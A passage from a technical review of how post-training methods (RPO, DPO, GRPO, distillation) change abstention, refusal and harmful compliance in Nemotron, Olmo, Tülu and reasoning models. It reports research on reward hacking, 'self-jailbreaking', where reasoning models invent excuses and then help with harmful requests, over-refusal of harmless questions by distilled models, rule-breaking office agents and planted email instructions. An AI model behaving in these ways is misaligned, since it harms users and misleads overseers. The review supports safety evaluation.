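This distance is zero when $a = b$. Suppose $\beta$ and $\eta$ are both 1, and training has made the chosen response three times as likely as before and the rejected response half as likely. The gap is then $\log 3 - \log 0.5 \approx 1.79$. If the reward model scored the responses 7.5 and 7.0, the target is 0.5, so RPO narrows the gap. If the scores were 7.5 and 3.5, the target is 4, so RPO keeps widening it. DPO would widen it in both cases. Sun and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of RPO in which the chosen response is infinitely better than the rejected one.

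RPO's loss also depends only on the gap, so it alone does not stop good responses from becoming less likely. NVIDIA added a small SFT term to both methods to reward the model for reproducing the chosen response.

In the Nemotron-4 recipe, DPO raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, only from 71.9% to 72.7%. Three later rounds of RPO raised it to 86.1%. But RPO used nearly twice as many examples as DPO and a looser quality filter, so the difference may not be due to the loss function.

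Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by treating one existing reward model as the true judge and measuring each method against it. The table gives the share of held-out chat prompts on which the trained model beat its own SFT checkpoint, according to that judge. Offline training uses responses collected beforehand, while in online training the model writes new ones as it learns.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Source of scores | 8B model | 70B model |
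|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 2 | true judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, offline | 2 | true judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, offline | 4 | true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, online | 4 | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO, online | 4 | learned imitation | 57.3% | 52.9% |

DPO did about as well as offline RPO, so ignoring the size of a difference did little harm here. The source of the scores mattered far more. For the last row, Sun and colleagues withheld the judge and trained a new reward model on its preferences, as if they were developers with only a set of human labels. As training went on, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. This is reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit a scorer's faults.

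### Conversation against exact instructions

*Llama-Nemotron* gives an early example of preference training on a reasoning model. NVIDIA trained the 49-billion-parameter Super with two 500-step rounds of online RPO, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Super's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. NVIDIA lists 88.3 for the released model. The Llama assistant from which NVIDIA made Super scored 72.9.

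NVIDIA set $\beta$ to 0.00001 and $\eta$ to 3 in these rounds. If these values are used in the RPO formula as written, a one-point difference in score corresponds to a target difference of 300,000 in log-probability, far more than training could produce. The target would therefore almost never have stopped the log-probability gap from widening. The scores still determined how strongly each comparison changed the model, but the reference model would have done little to limit how far the trained model drifted from it.

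Scores on the other benchmarks also rose, except on IFEval. NVIDIA had not chosen the prompts or the reward model to target mathematics, science or function calling, and speculates that preference training helped the model use knowledge it already had.

Before the preference training, NVIDIA tried to reverse the drop in IFEval after SFT with fewer than 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Each prompt contained one to ten detailed instructions, and a program checked whether the response followed them. This helped raise Super's score with reasoning on from 81.9% after SFT to 89.2% in the released model, compared with 92.1% for its Llama parent.

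NVIDIA found that training for either IFEval or Arena-Hard could lower the score on the other. For Super, it merged checkpoints and chose a result that balanced the two scores. Merging gave mixed results on the other models, so NVIDIA did not use it for them.

The conflict seems to come from what the preference scores reward rather than from RPO itself. Nemotron-4's preference data included instruction-following prompts for which a program picked the better response, and RPO raised the model's IFEval score. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model, NVIDIA ran a round of RPO aimed at instruction following, and IFEval rose from 69.9% after SFT to 79.3% with reasoning on and 82.1% with it off.

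Super's preference training rewarded responses that the reward model scored as more helpful. It did not separately check whether the model should have refused or whether a confident answer was true. If the people who labelled the original pairs tended to prefer answers to refusals, the reward model may have learned the same preference, and training would then weaken refusal. Training could equally strengthen refusal if the labellers favoured caution. Neither Arena-Hard nor IFEval would detect either change, so a developer would have to test refusal and factual accuracy before and after this stage.

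### Reward models that reason

By the time it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had noticed that larger, more capable models were better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the model being trained. NVIDIA gives no measurements, but the observation fits the experiment by Sun and colleagues. When they replaced the true judge with the learned one, the 8B model's win rate fell by 21 points and the 70B model's by 33. This support is weak because they ran the 70B model only once.

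NVIDIA responded with a generative reward model, a language model that reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about them, and then scores and ranks them. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning to predict the right scores and order. If a developer supplies principles for the comparison, the reward model judges the responses on each principle and then overall. NVIDIA uses only the overall scores to train the chat model.

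The reasoning helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new reward model from the 550-billion-parameter Ultra itself. NVIDIA trained the chat teacher over several rounds, testing it for weaknesses after each and collecting data to correct them. The principles let NVIDIA change what it rewarded without retraining the reward model.

Even a strong reward model scores a response mainly from the text it is given. If the response includes an invented date that the reward model cannot detect as false, the extra detail may earn a higher score than an admission of doubt. Nemotron 3 Ultra's abstention teacher was meant to address this problem separately.

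### Teaching a model to call tools

A model can learn the format of a tool call from a few examples, but an agent also needs to ask for missing details, choose each call based on the last result, and stop at the right time. Training with real customers and live databases would be slow and risky, so developers simulate both.

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used language models to invent business domains, write customer-service policies and tools for each, and describe customers, each with a background and an inquiry. One model then played the customer and another the assistant, with simulated tool results. NVIDIA ran 16 conversations for each combination of policy and customer, and a model judged the steps and outcome of each conversation. NVIDIA dropped the combinations in which every conversation succeeded or every conversation failed, and kept the successful conversations from the rest as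 SFT examples. This produced 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, compared with 15,588 in five domains for Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA used a similar method for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Reinforcement learning on whole conversations is slow, because some need many more turns than others. In the distillation stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA had the model write only one turn of most agentic tasks. For the tool-use teacher, it added tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones, to discourage the model from ending a conversation too early.

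A reward for the final outcome can reinforce bad steps along the way. NVIDIA used GRPO to train Nemotron 3 Ultra's software-engineering teacher to repair code, rewarding each attempt according to whether it passed hidden tests. An attempt could pass despite containing a broken tool call, and GRPO would then make that call more likely too. NVIDIA therefore gave a negative advantage to the tokens of malformed reasoning and tool calls. It had also removed recorded attempts with a high rate of malformed calls from its SFT data for software engineering. To keep the agent from passing by looking up the official repair, NVIDIA deleted later versions of the code from the test environment and blocked the network routes to them.

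On TauBench Telecom, which tests customer service for a simulated telephone company, Ultra's score rose from 55.7 after SFT to 82.7 after RLVR and 92.9 after distillation. Tool calling can also change without training aimed at it. On the tool-calling test BFCL V2 Live, the older *Llama-Nemotron* Super scored 62.5% after SFT with reasoning off and 73.9% in its released form. The training between those two measurements included runs for instruction following and chat, neither of which targeted tool calling. With reasoning on, the score hardly changed (73.3% to 73.7%).

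### From request to reward

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a reward that covers side effects as well as success. Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in the results. Each task puts the model inside a simulated company with working mail, chat, calendar, ticket and file systems. Experts list what the request requires and what must not change.

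Suppose a user asks the model to move Thursday's supplier meeting to Friday and tell the three people attending. The task has four requirements, one for the meeting and one for each message, and the model must not change any other appointment.

1. The model searches the calendar, and the tool returns the meeting's identifier, time and attendees.
2. The model calls the calendar tool again with the identifier and the new time, and the tool confirms the change.
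3. The model sends the messages and tells the user that the meeting has moved.
4. A judge model compares the final state of the calendar and mail, and the reply, with the list.

The reward is the share of requirements met, but a prohibited change or an unrequested side effect reduces it to zero or below. In a group of four attempts, one might do everything correctly and get 1. Two might forget one attendee and get 0.75 each, and the last might delete another appointment to make room and get 0. The average is 0.625. Mehta and Chen subtract the average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.375, +0.125, +0.125 and −0.625. Training makes the first three attempts more likely, including the two that forgot an attendee, and the fourth less likely.

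Mehta and Chen trained Nemotron 3.5 Super this way and tested it on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks from another group. The share of tasks completed rose from 14.8% to 27.5%, and the share in which the model broke at least one rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. They also trained a separate copy on questions about PDF documents, without any office tools. This copy completed 8 points more of the AutomationBench tasks than the original model, but the share with a broken rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The 95% interval for that increase is 1.7 to 9.0 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more active agent may simply have more opportunities to break a rule, but the training still led to more rule-breaking, and its reward did not cover those rules. The starting figures differ because the two comparisons used different deployments of the model.

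The office reward could also discourage the model from obeying planted instructions. If an email in the simulated mailbox contained an instruction to forward a file to a stranger, following it would be an unrequested side effect. But the model can learn this from the penalty only if some training tasks contain such emails.

The same training may also make the model more inclined to take direction from what it reads. The original model often acted without finding the rule that governed the task. It never opened the inbox or the company chat in 74.3% of AutomationBench tasks, and training reduced this to 41.2%. Checking them is often right, since a colleague's message may contain a rule that the model must follow. However, rewarding the model for following such rules does not by itself teach it which messages have the authority to set them. Developers therefore have a reason to test the trained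 model with planted instructions, though this is not evidence that the model would obey them.

### Searching, reading and citing

Answering from documents requires the model to find the relevant passage and keep to it. NVIDIA's SFT data for Nemotron-4 included questions about financial reports and tables. To reduce hallucination, NVIDIA also added examples in which the model declined tasks that needed internet access. A model with a search tool can attempt many of those tasks, so it needs to learn when searching will help and when to give up.

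NVIDIA uses Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as links between entities, to make questions that need several searches. A program chooses a well-connected entity and follows four to eight random links. For example, it might go from a film to its director, the city where the director was born, the river that runs through that city, and the sea the river flows into. A language model turns the chain into a question about the sea and rewrites it to hide the entities in between. Another model answers the question by searching the web, and its record of searches, results and reasoning becomes an SFT example.

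The data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also included 21,700 examples from OpenResearcher, a public collection of research tasks. The OpenResearcher examples are recordings of gpt-oss-120b working with an offline index of 15 million web documents and tools to search for pages, open a page and find exact text within it. In a typical example, the model breaks the question into parts, opens promising pages, locates the evidence and writes an answer from it. NVIDIA added harder questions that took 50 to 100 searches. On BrowseComp, a test of questions that require persistent web browsing, Ultra's score rose from 14.3 after SFT to 31.0 after RLVR and 44.4 after distillation.

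Imitating these examples could well reduce unsupported claims, because the model practises finding the evidence before it answers. But a reward for the correct final answer would be the same whether the model remembered the answer, found it on an unreliable page or read it in a good source.

In a long search, the results may exceed the amount of text that the model can process at once. NVIDIA trained the search teacher mainly to discard all its earlier search results when this happens, so that it can continue the search. The model may then write an answer when the page that supported it is no longer in the prompt. An evaluation of unsupported claims should therefore include searches long enough to make the model discard results.

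NVIDIA trained citation through another teacher, which learned several styles of inline reference to parts of a supplied document. NVIDIA describes this as formatting training, alongside structured output and markdown styles. A program can confirm that a reference has the right format and points to a section that exists, but checking whether the section supports the sentence requires reading both. A model rewarded only for format could attach a correctly formatted citation to a claim that the source contradicts.

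## Safety behaviour measured at successive training stages

Testing one model after each stage of its post-training keeps the architecture and pre-training fixed, so differences between the scores come from the training in between or from chance. NVIDIA did this with Nemotron 3 Ultra on AA-Omniscience, the test of short factual questions that a model may decline to answer. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists the non-hallucination rates below, which are roughly the share of questions on which the model abstained, out of those it did not get right.

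| Checkpoint | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 4.8% |
| After RLVR | 46.3% |
| After the first round of distillation | 77.9% |
| After the second round of distillation | 78.7% |
| Specialist teacher | 87.0% |

After SFT, the model gave a false answer to about 95% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with about 21% for the final model.

NVIDIA calculates that distillation closed 80% of the gap between the RLVR checkpoint and the teacher, compared with 17% on Humanity's Last Exam. This fits NVIDIA's view that a teacher mainly strengthens what the student already does some of the time, since the RLVR checkpoint already abstained on nearly half the questions it could not answer.

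### Better judgement or more silence

NVIDIA's stage table does not include accuracy, which would help to show whether Ultra became better at judging when to answer or simply abstained more.

NVIDIA reports that the final model answered 24.1% of the questions correctly. An earlier checkpoint, which NVIDIA used to test ways of compressing the parameters, answered about 30% correctly and had a non-hallucination rate of about 52%. NVIDIA does not identify this checkpoint, but its scores resemble those of the model after RLVR. It scored 79 on a test of following exact instructions and 25 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 78 and 26 for the RLVR checkpoint. Compression probably did not affect the comparison much, because accuracy hardly changed between the lightest and heaviest compression.

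The table uses these figures to estimate what each model did with 100 questions, counting any partially correct answers as abstentions. It also includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another open-weight model in NVIDIA's comparison, which had an accuracy of 39.9% and a non-hallucination rate of 2.8%.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of its answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Ultra checkpoint | 30 | 34 | 36 | 47% |
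| Final Ultra | 24 | 16 | 60 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 58 | 2 | 41% |

The final Ultra attempted about 24 fewer questions than the earlier checkpoint, giving 6 fewer correct answers and 18 fewer wrong ones. If it had abstained at random, it would have lost about 11 correct answers, because 47% of the checkpoint's answers were right. So the later training seems to have made the model somewhat better at withholding wrong answers rather than correct ones. Ultra would be the better choice for a user who cannot check its answers, but one who checks every answer might prefer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gives more correct ones.

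### When guessing pays

A simple calculation shows why a model trained only on correctness would tend to guess. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $a$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p$ on average:

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p$$

Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever $p > a$. If abstentions score 0, guessing is better however small the chance of success. If they score 0.3, the model does better to abstain on any question that it has less than a 30% chance of getting right.

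A developer can also raise the threshold by penalising wrong answers. With a penalty of $c$, a guess earns $p - (1 - p)c$, which exceeds $a$ when

$$p > \frac{a + c}{1 + c}$$

The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which corresponds to $a = 0$ and $c = 1$. A model therefore maximizes its expected index by answering only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

GRPO applies the same logic by comparing attempts at one question. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts: 2 are correct, 10 are wrong and 4 are abstentions. If abstentions earn 0, they get the same advantage as the wrong answers, −0.38, and training makes them less likely. If they earn 0.3, their advantage is +0.30, while the wrong answers get −0.61 and the correct ones +2.44. If none of the 16 attempts is correct and abstentions earn 0, every advantage is zero. A reward for correctness alone can therefore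 discourage abstention on questions the model sometimes gets right, and it never encourages abstention on questions the model always gets wrong.

### How NVIDIA rewarded abstention

Ultra learned to abstain from a specialist teacher for both factuality and instruction following. NVIDIA trained this teacher by reinforcement learning, starting from the RLVR checkpoint. Some tasks rewarded it for abstaining when unsure instead of answering incorrectly. The others covered strict formats, instructions that change mid-conversation, and chat preferences.

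NVIDIA adjusted the abstention reward during training to balance accuracy with reducing hallucinations. It doesn't report the values, but the threshold suggests why a fixed reward might fail. If $a$ is too high, the model abstains on questions it would probably get right. In the extreme case, the model abstains in all 16 attempts at a question, so every attempt earns the same reward and GRPO provides no training signal to start answering again. NVIDIA says it included the chat-preference data partly to avoid "behavioral collapse", in which the model settles into a narrow way of responding.

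The teacher's rate rose from 46.3% to 87.0% during this training. This is good evidence that rewarding abstention works, at least for this kind of question, although the other tasks may have contributed.

The earlier rise, from 4.8% to 46.3% during RLVR, is harder to explain. NVIDIA names no abstention tasks in that stage, although some of the broader categories could have included tasks that rewarded abstaining. Ultra may also have abstained more because it got better at following instructions. The Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident, and Ultra's score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 62.3 to 78.4 during the same stage. If that is the reason, the improvement might not carry over to users who ask questions without that instruction.

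### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention on a different sort of question from AA-Omniscience, which asks for facts that an expert would know. Most of the *AbstentionBench* questions on which a model should abstain have no definite answer, or can't be answered without more information. In the paper's opening example, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

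The benchmark combines 20 data sets and includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions, alongside answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions into six categories: the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's meaning is unclear. They found 17 of the data sets in earlier research and made the other three from existing mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question, which can remove all the numbers from a word problem.

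The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out a mistaken assumption. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that none was reliable across the data sets. Performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models do, but the comparisons between training stages are still informative.

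For those comparisons, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI applied to Llama 3.1. The institute released a checkpoint from each stage. The table shows recall and, for answerable questions, accuracy.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Abstention recall | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| 8B | Accuracy | 42% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
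| 70B | Abstention recall | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 70B | Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR degrades abstention. The threshold predicts this direction, since Tülu's RLVR rewarded correct mathematics and compliance with checkable instructions. But the fall is only one or two points, far smaller than the judge's error rate, and a slight change in how the model phrases its doubts could produce it. The ten-point gain from DPO is much clearer.

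The averages also hide a decline that began earlier. On questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, the 8B model's recall dropped sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu's training data contained too few questions of this kind. The data did include training examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, and this may have inflated Tülu's scores on some other kinds of question.

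The choice of recipe mattered more than the RLVR stage. Meta's assistant version of the same 8B base model had a recall of 66%, 15 points higher than the finished Tülu model, but was less accurate (70% against 75%).

### A larger fall in reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the assistants they were built from. One was DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B. The other was s1.1, which academic researchers made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B for reasoning.

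| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 points, while accuracy rose slightly. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which such models are strongest. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the models often made one up and used it in their solution.

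Doubt appeared more often in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. Recall rose when the judge also read the traces, so in at least some cases a model gave a definite answer after a trace that contained doubt. But the judge then counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, particularly for s1.1, whose traces contain a lot of self-questioning.

The test may have exaggerated the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues inserted the words "Final Answer" after the trace to make the reasoning models conclude, but they didn't do this for the ordinary assistants. This cue could discourage a model from replying that the question has no answer.

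When s1.1's reasoning limit was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse, depending on the data set. OpenAI's o1 showed no such pattern. On the altered graduate-level science questions, its abstention recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

Both open reasoning models learned by imitating another model's traces, not through RLVR, so SFT on worked solutions may have caused the large fall in recall. If nearly every example ends with an answer, a model may well learn that every problem has one. Ultra's rate of 4.8% after SFT would fit this explanation, but NVIDIA gives no score for the base model, so SFT may not have made Ultra's guessing any worse.

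### Why Ultra improved where others declined

The results for Ultra and the other models are compatible because their training rewarded different behaviours. Tülu's RLVR did not reward expressing uncertainty, and the model's recall fell slightly. NVIDIA rewarded abstention directly when it trained the specialist teacher, and distillation passed much of that behaviour on to Ultra. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase or decrease abstention, depending on what the reward covers.

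The two tests also measure different skills. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can judge if it remembers a fact, while doing well on AbstentionBench often requires noticing that a question leaves out information that no amount of knowledge would supply. Ultra could therefore have learned to decline obscure factual questions but still make up missing details, such as the dog's weight.

AA-Omniscience's prompt also explicitly invites the model to abstain, whereas the prompts in the main AbstentionBench tests do not. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing when to abstain, abstention recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in unnecessary abstention. Some of the ability to abstain must therefore survive reasoning training, and a developer can recover part of it without retraining the model. Running Ultra's checkpoints through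 AbstentionBench with and without such a prompt would show how much of its improvement depends on being told to abstain.

### Refusal across the Olmo 3 checkpoints

The clearest stage-by-stage evidence on refusal comes from Olmo 3, another model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). From one base model, it trained a Think version, which writes a reasoning trace, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but with different data.

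In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on harmful requests from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. They took one response to each request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantial help with it. The table shows the harmful compliance rates.

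| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The base model complied with 39% of requests, but it did not necessarily refuse the rest, because a model that rambles or continues the question also fails to help. Even so, both versions complied far less often after SFT.

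DPO then raised harmful compliance in both versions. Reinforcement learning lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model was still more compliant than after SFT. On AILuminate's 1,200 prompts, its harmful answers rose from about 58 to 118, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The Think model's rise on the same test, from 13.8% to 15.3%, could easily be chance.

The increase in compliance after DPO supports the concern that preference training can unintentionally weaken refusal. Ettinger and colleagues designed the Instruct preference data to improve multi-turn conversation and encourage concise answers. Latif and colleagues did not test why compliance rose or measure over-refusal on these checkpoints. If the SFT checkpoint also refused many harmless requests, DPO may have reduced some of those unnecessary refusals along with the appropriate ones.

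The final Think model complied more often than the final Instruct model, by about 4 points on SORRY-Bench and 6 on AILuminate. Latif and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models differ in training data and objectives. The difference was already present after SFT, so the later stages did not create it. These rates cover only the final answer, not the reasoning trace.

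Five of the twelve checkpoints come from an experiment called RL-Zero, in which the institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Their harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench varied widely with the tasks:

| RL-Zero training tasks | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Exact instructions | 10.3% |
| Mixture | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |
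| None (base model) | 39.0% |

The model trained on general tasks complied more often than the base model on both collections, possibly because it had become better at giving helpful answers without learning which requests to refuse. The low figure for exact instructions may not reflect refusal, since a model that handles these requests badly would also score well. The figures show that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a label to predict how harmful compliance will change.

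Preference training with DPO raised abstention in Tülu by about ten points but raised harmful compliance in Olmo. The models and data differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a developer should not assume that a model that abstains more often after training will also refuse harmful requests more often.

### The scores that developers leave out

NVIDIA's stage table for Ultra covers eleven tests, mostly of agent tasks, coding, reasoning and instruction following. Omniscience is the only one that measures any of the three safety behaviours. Although Ultra had safety training, neither the stage table nor the main table of final results includes a harmful compliance rate, an over-refusal rate or an attack success rate. For planted instructions, NVIDIA says it applied its fixed rule during evaluation as well as training, so it presumably has the scores.

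The earlier *Llama-Nemotron* results cover mathematics, science, coding, tool calling, instruction following and chat, but not refusal, hallucination or prompt injection. They would not have shown a drop in refusal like the one NVIDIA caught in instruction following.

NVIDIA lists the base model, the final model, a compressed copy of the final model and the reward model used for chat as the released checkpoints for Ultra. The list does not include the SFT and RLVR checkpoints, so researchers outside NVIDIA cannot repeat on Ultra what Latif and colleagues did on Olmo.

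## Released reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

The Allen Institute is unusual in releasing the checkpoints between its training stages. For most reasoning models, testers can only compare the finished model with the public model its developer started from, on the same questions.

The results are hard to explain because so much differs within a pair. NVIDIA, for example, both shrank and retrained Llama 3.3 70B to make Llama-Nemotron Super. Only one model in a pair writes a reasoning trace, and testers often run the two with different system prompts and sampling settings.

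Some comparisons may also use the wrong parent model. Many of these tests include DeepSeek's small distilled models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek made two of them from the pre-trained models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the similarly named assistants that Meta and Alibaba built on those models. If a distilled model refuses less than the assistant, distillation did not necessarily reduce its refusals, because its actual parent may never have learned to refuse reliably.

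### Harmful requests without a disguise

The largest reported gap in refusal comes from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025). Yong and Bach gave 313 plainly harmful requests to nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and to the ordinary models they treated as the parents. The developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics, science or code, using SFT, reinforcement learning or both. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the parents.

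The clearest comparison is between s1.1-7B and the model it was built from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already an assistant. s1.1-7B differs only by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples from science, mathematics and puzzles, yet its harmful compliance rate was 80%. Yong and Bach then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of data, and its rate was 82%.

The test result for NVIDIA's model is harder to interpret. NVIDIA trained this 1.5-billion-parameter research model by reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach compare it with a Qwen assistant, but acknowledge that NVIDIA started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models. The distillation could therefore account for all of the NVIDIA model's harmful compliance.

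The size of the gap depends partly on how Yong and Bach measured it. They had GPT-5 score each final answer from 1 to 5 and counted any score above 1 as harmful. The harmful rates therefore include answers that scored 2, which are mostly unhelpful but contain one useful detail or some vague guidance. This low threshold cannot explain the gap by itself, because it applied equally to the parent models. In the s1.1-7B cases they studied more closely, about 90% of the answers reached a score of 3, which means an accurate outline with some specific details.

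Yong and Bach also limited the traces to 500 tokens, although they allowed 8,000 when testing mathematics and science. The limit could have affected the results in either direction, since a longer trace has more room for reasoning that leads to a refusal but also for reasoning that justifies helping. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that cutting traces short made two of DeepSeek's distilled models refuse more often. If the same holds here, the limit made the models look safer than they are.

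Tests with other requests and judges found lower rates of harmful compliance. Yin and colleagues used a different set of harmful requests and a smaller judge model, and measured rates of 31% and 32% in two distilled models that Yong and Bach had also tested. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports just over 40% on one set of requests and nearly 30% on another for OT-7B, a reasoning model built on the same Qwen assistant as s1.1-7B. These rates are still far above those of the assistants in Yong and Bach's test, so the gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the test.

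*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for both harmful answers and over-refusal, which the figures above don't include. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, 80% of the ordinary assistants' responses were safe, compared with 20% of the distilled models'. But when asked whether the behaviour in a short scenario was morally wrong, the distilled models refused to answer 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the assistants. The distilled models were apparently worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more willing to help.

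Models trained by SFT on reasoning traces refused 83% of the moral questions. This looks more like a malfunction than caution, because they also refused 74% of questions about 2023 news and answered almost none correctly.

### Self-jailbreaking

The gap could exist because reasoning training makes models less able to recognise harmful requests. Yong and Bach tested this by asking the reasoning models to label each of the 313 requests as safe or unsafe. The models labelled between 95% and 99% of them "unsafe". This result alone is weak evidence that the models can tell harmful requests from safe ones, because every request was harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

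In many of the reasoning traces, the model identifies a request as harmful and then supplies an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned. Yong and Bach call this "self-jailbreaking" because the model produces the sort of excuse that a user might write in a jailbreak. In one example, a user asks how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model raises the possibility that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, then helps.

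Yong and Bach identified six kinds of justification. The model may assume that the user means well, that the situation is hypothetical, that helping would have some benefit, that a legal exception applies, that the request is for education, or that it is for fiction. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning trace.

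The models do not seem to have copied these excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's 1,000 training examples for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and found none. The model may have learned from mathematics to consider other readings of a problem and keep going until it had an answer, and then done the same with requests it should have refused.

Self-jailbreaking accounts for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In many of the others, the model helped without giving an excuse. GPT-5 identified which traces contained justifications, with 94% precision and 93% recall on 250 hand-labelled traces, so missed cases are unlikely to explain most of the remainder.

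### Compliance and perceived harm inside the model

A model might already be bound to comply before it writes a justification, in which case the justification would not affect whether it complies. To investigate this, Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a token.

They first looked for a pattern of activations that corresponds to compliance. They gave the Qwen parent 100 questions about safety-related topics, with system prompts that told it either to help with everything or to refuse everything. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave a direction $v_l$ for each layer $l$. They found a direction for perceived harm in the same way, using system prompts that told the model to classify every request as harmful or every request as harmless. The score at layer $l$ is then

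$$s_l = \frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at the last token of a sentence, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and $\lVert V \rVert$ is the length of a vector made by joining the directions from all the layers. A higher score means the activation points further in the direction being measured.

At the end of a harmful request, the parent's compliance score was strongly negative, while s1.1-7B's was strongly positive. The reasoning model was already more inclined to help before it started its trace, which may be why it often complied without an excuse.

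Yong and Bach then tested the effect of the excuses. Whenever s1.1-7B wrote a sentence making an excuse, they kept the text before it and had the model rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking. The table shows how the scores changed across 102 hand-labelled cases.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original justification | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
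| Replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The justifications changed the model's internal state. Artificially raising perceived harm after a justification made the model refuse more often, so perceived harm influences refusal. This result does not prove that the earlier fall in perceived harm caused the harmful answer, because raising it might make the model refuse regardless of what it had written before.

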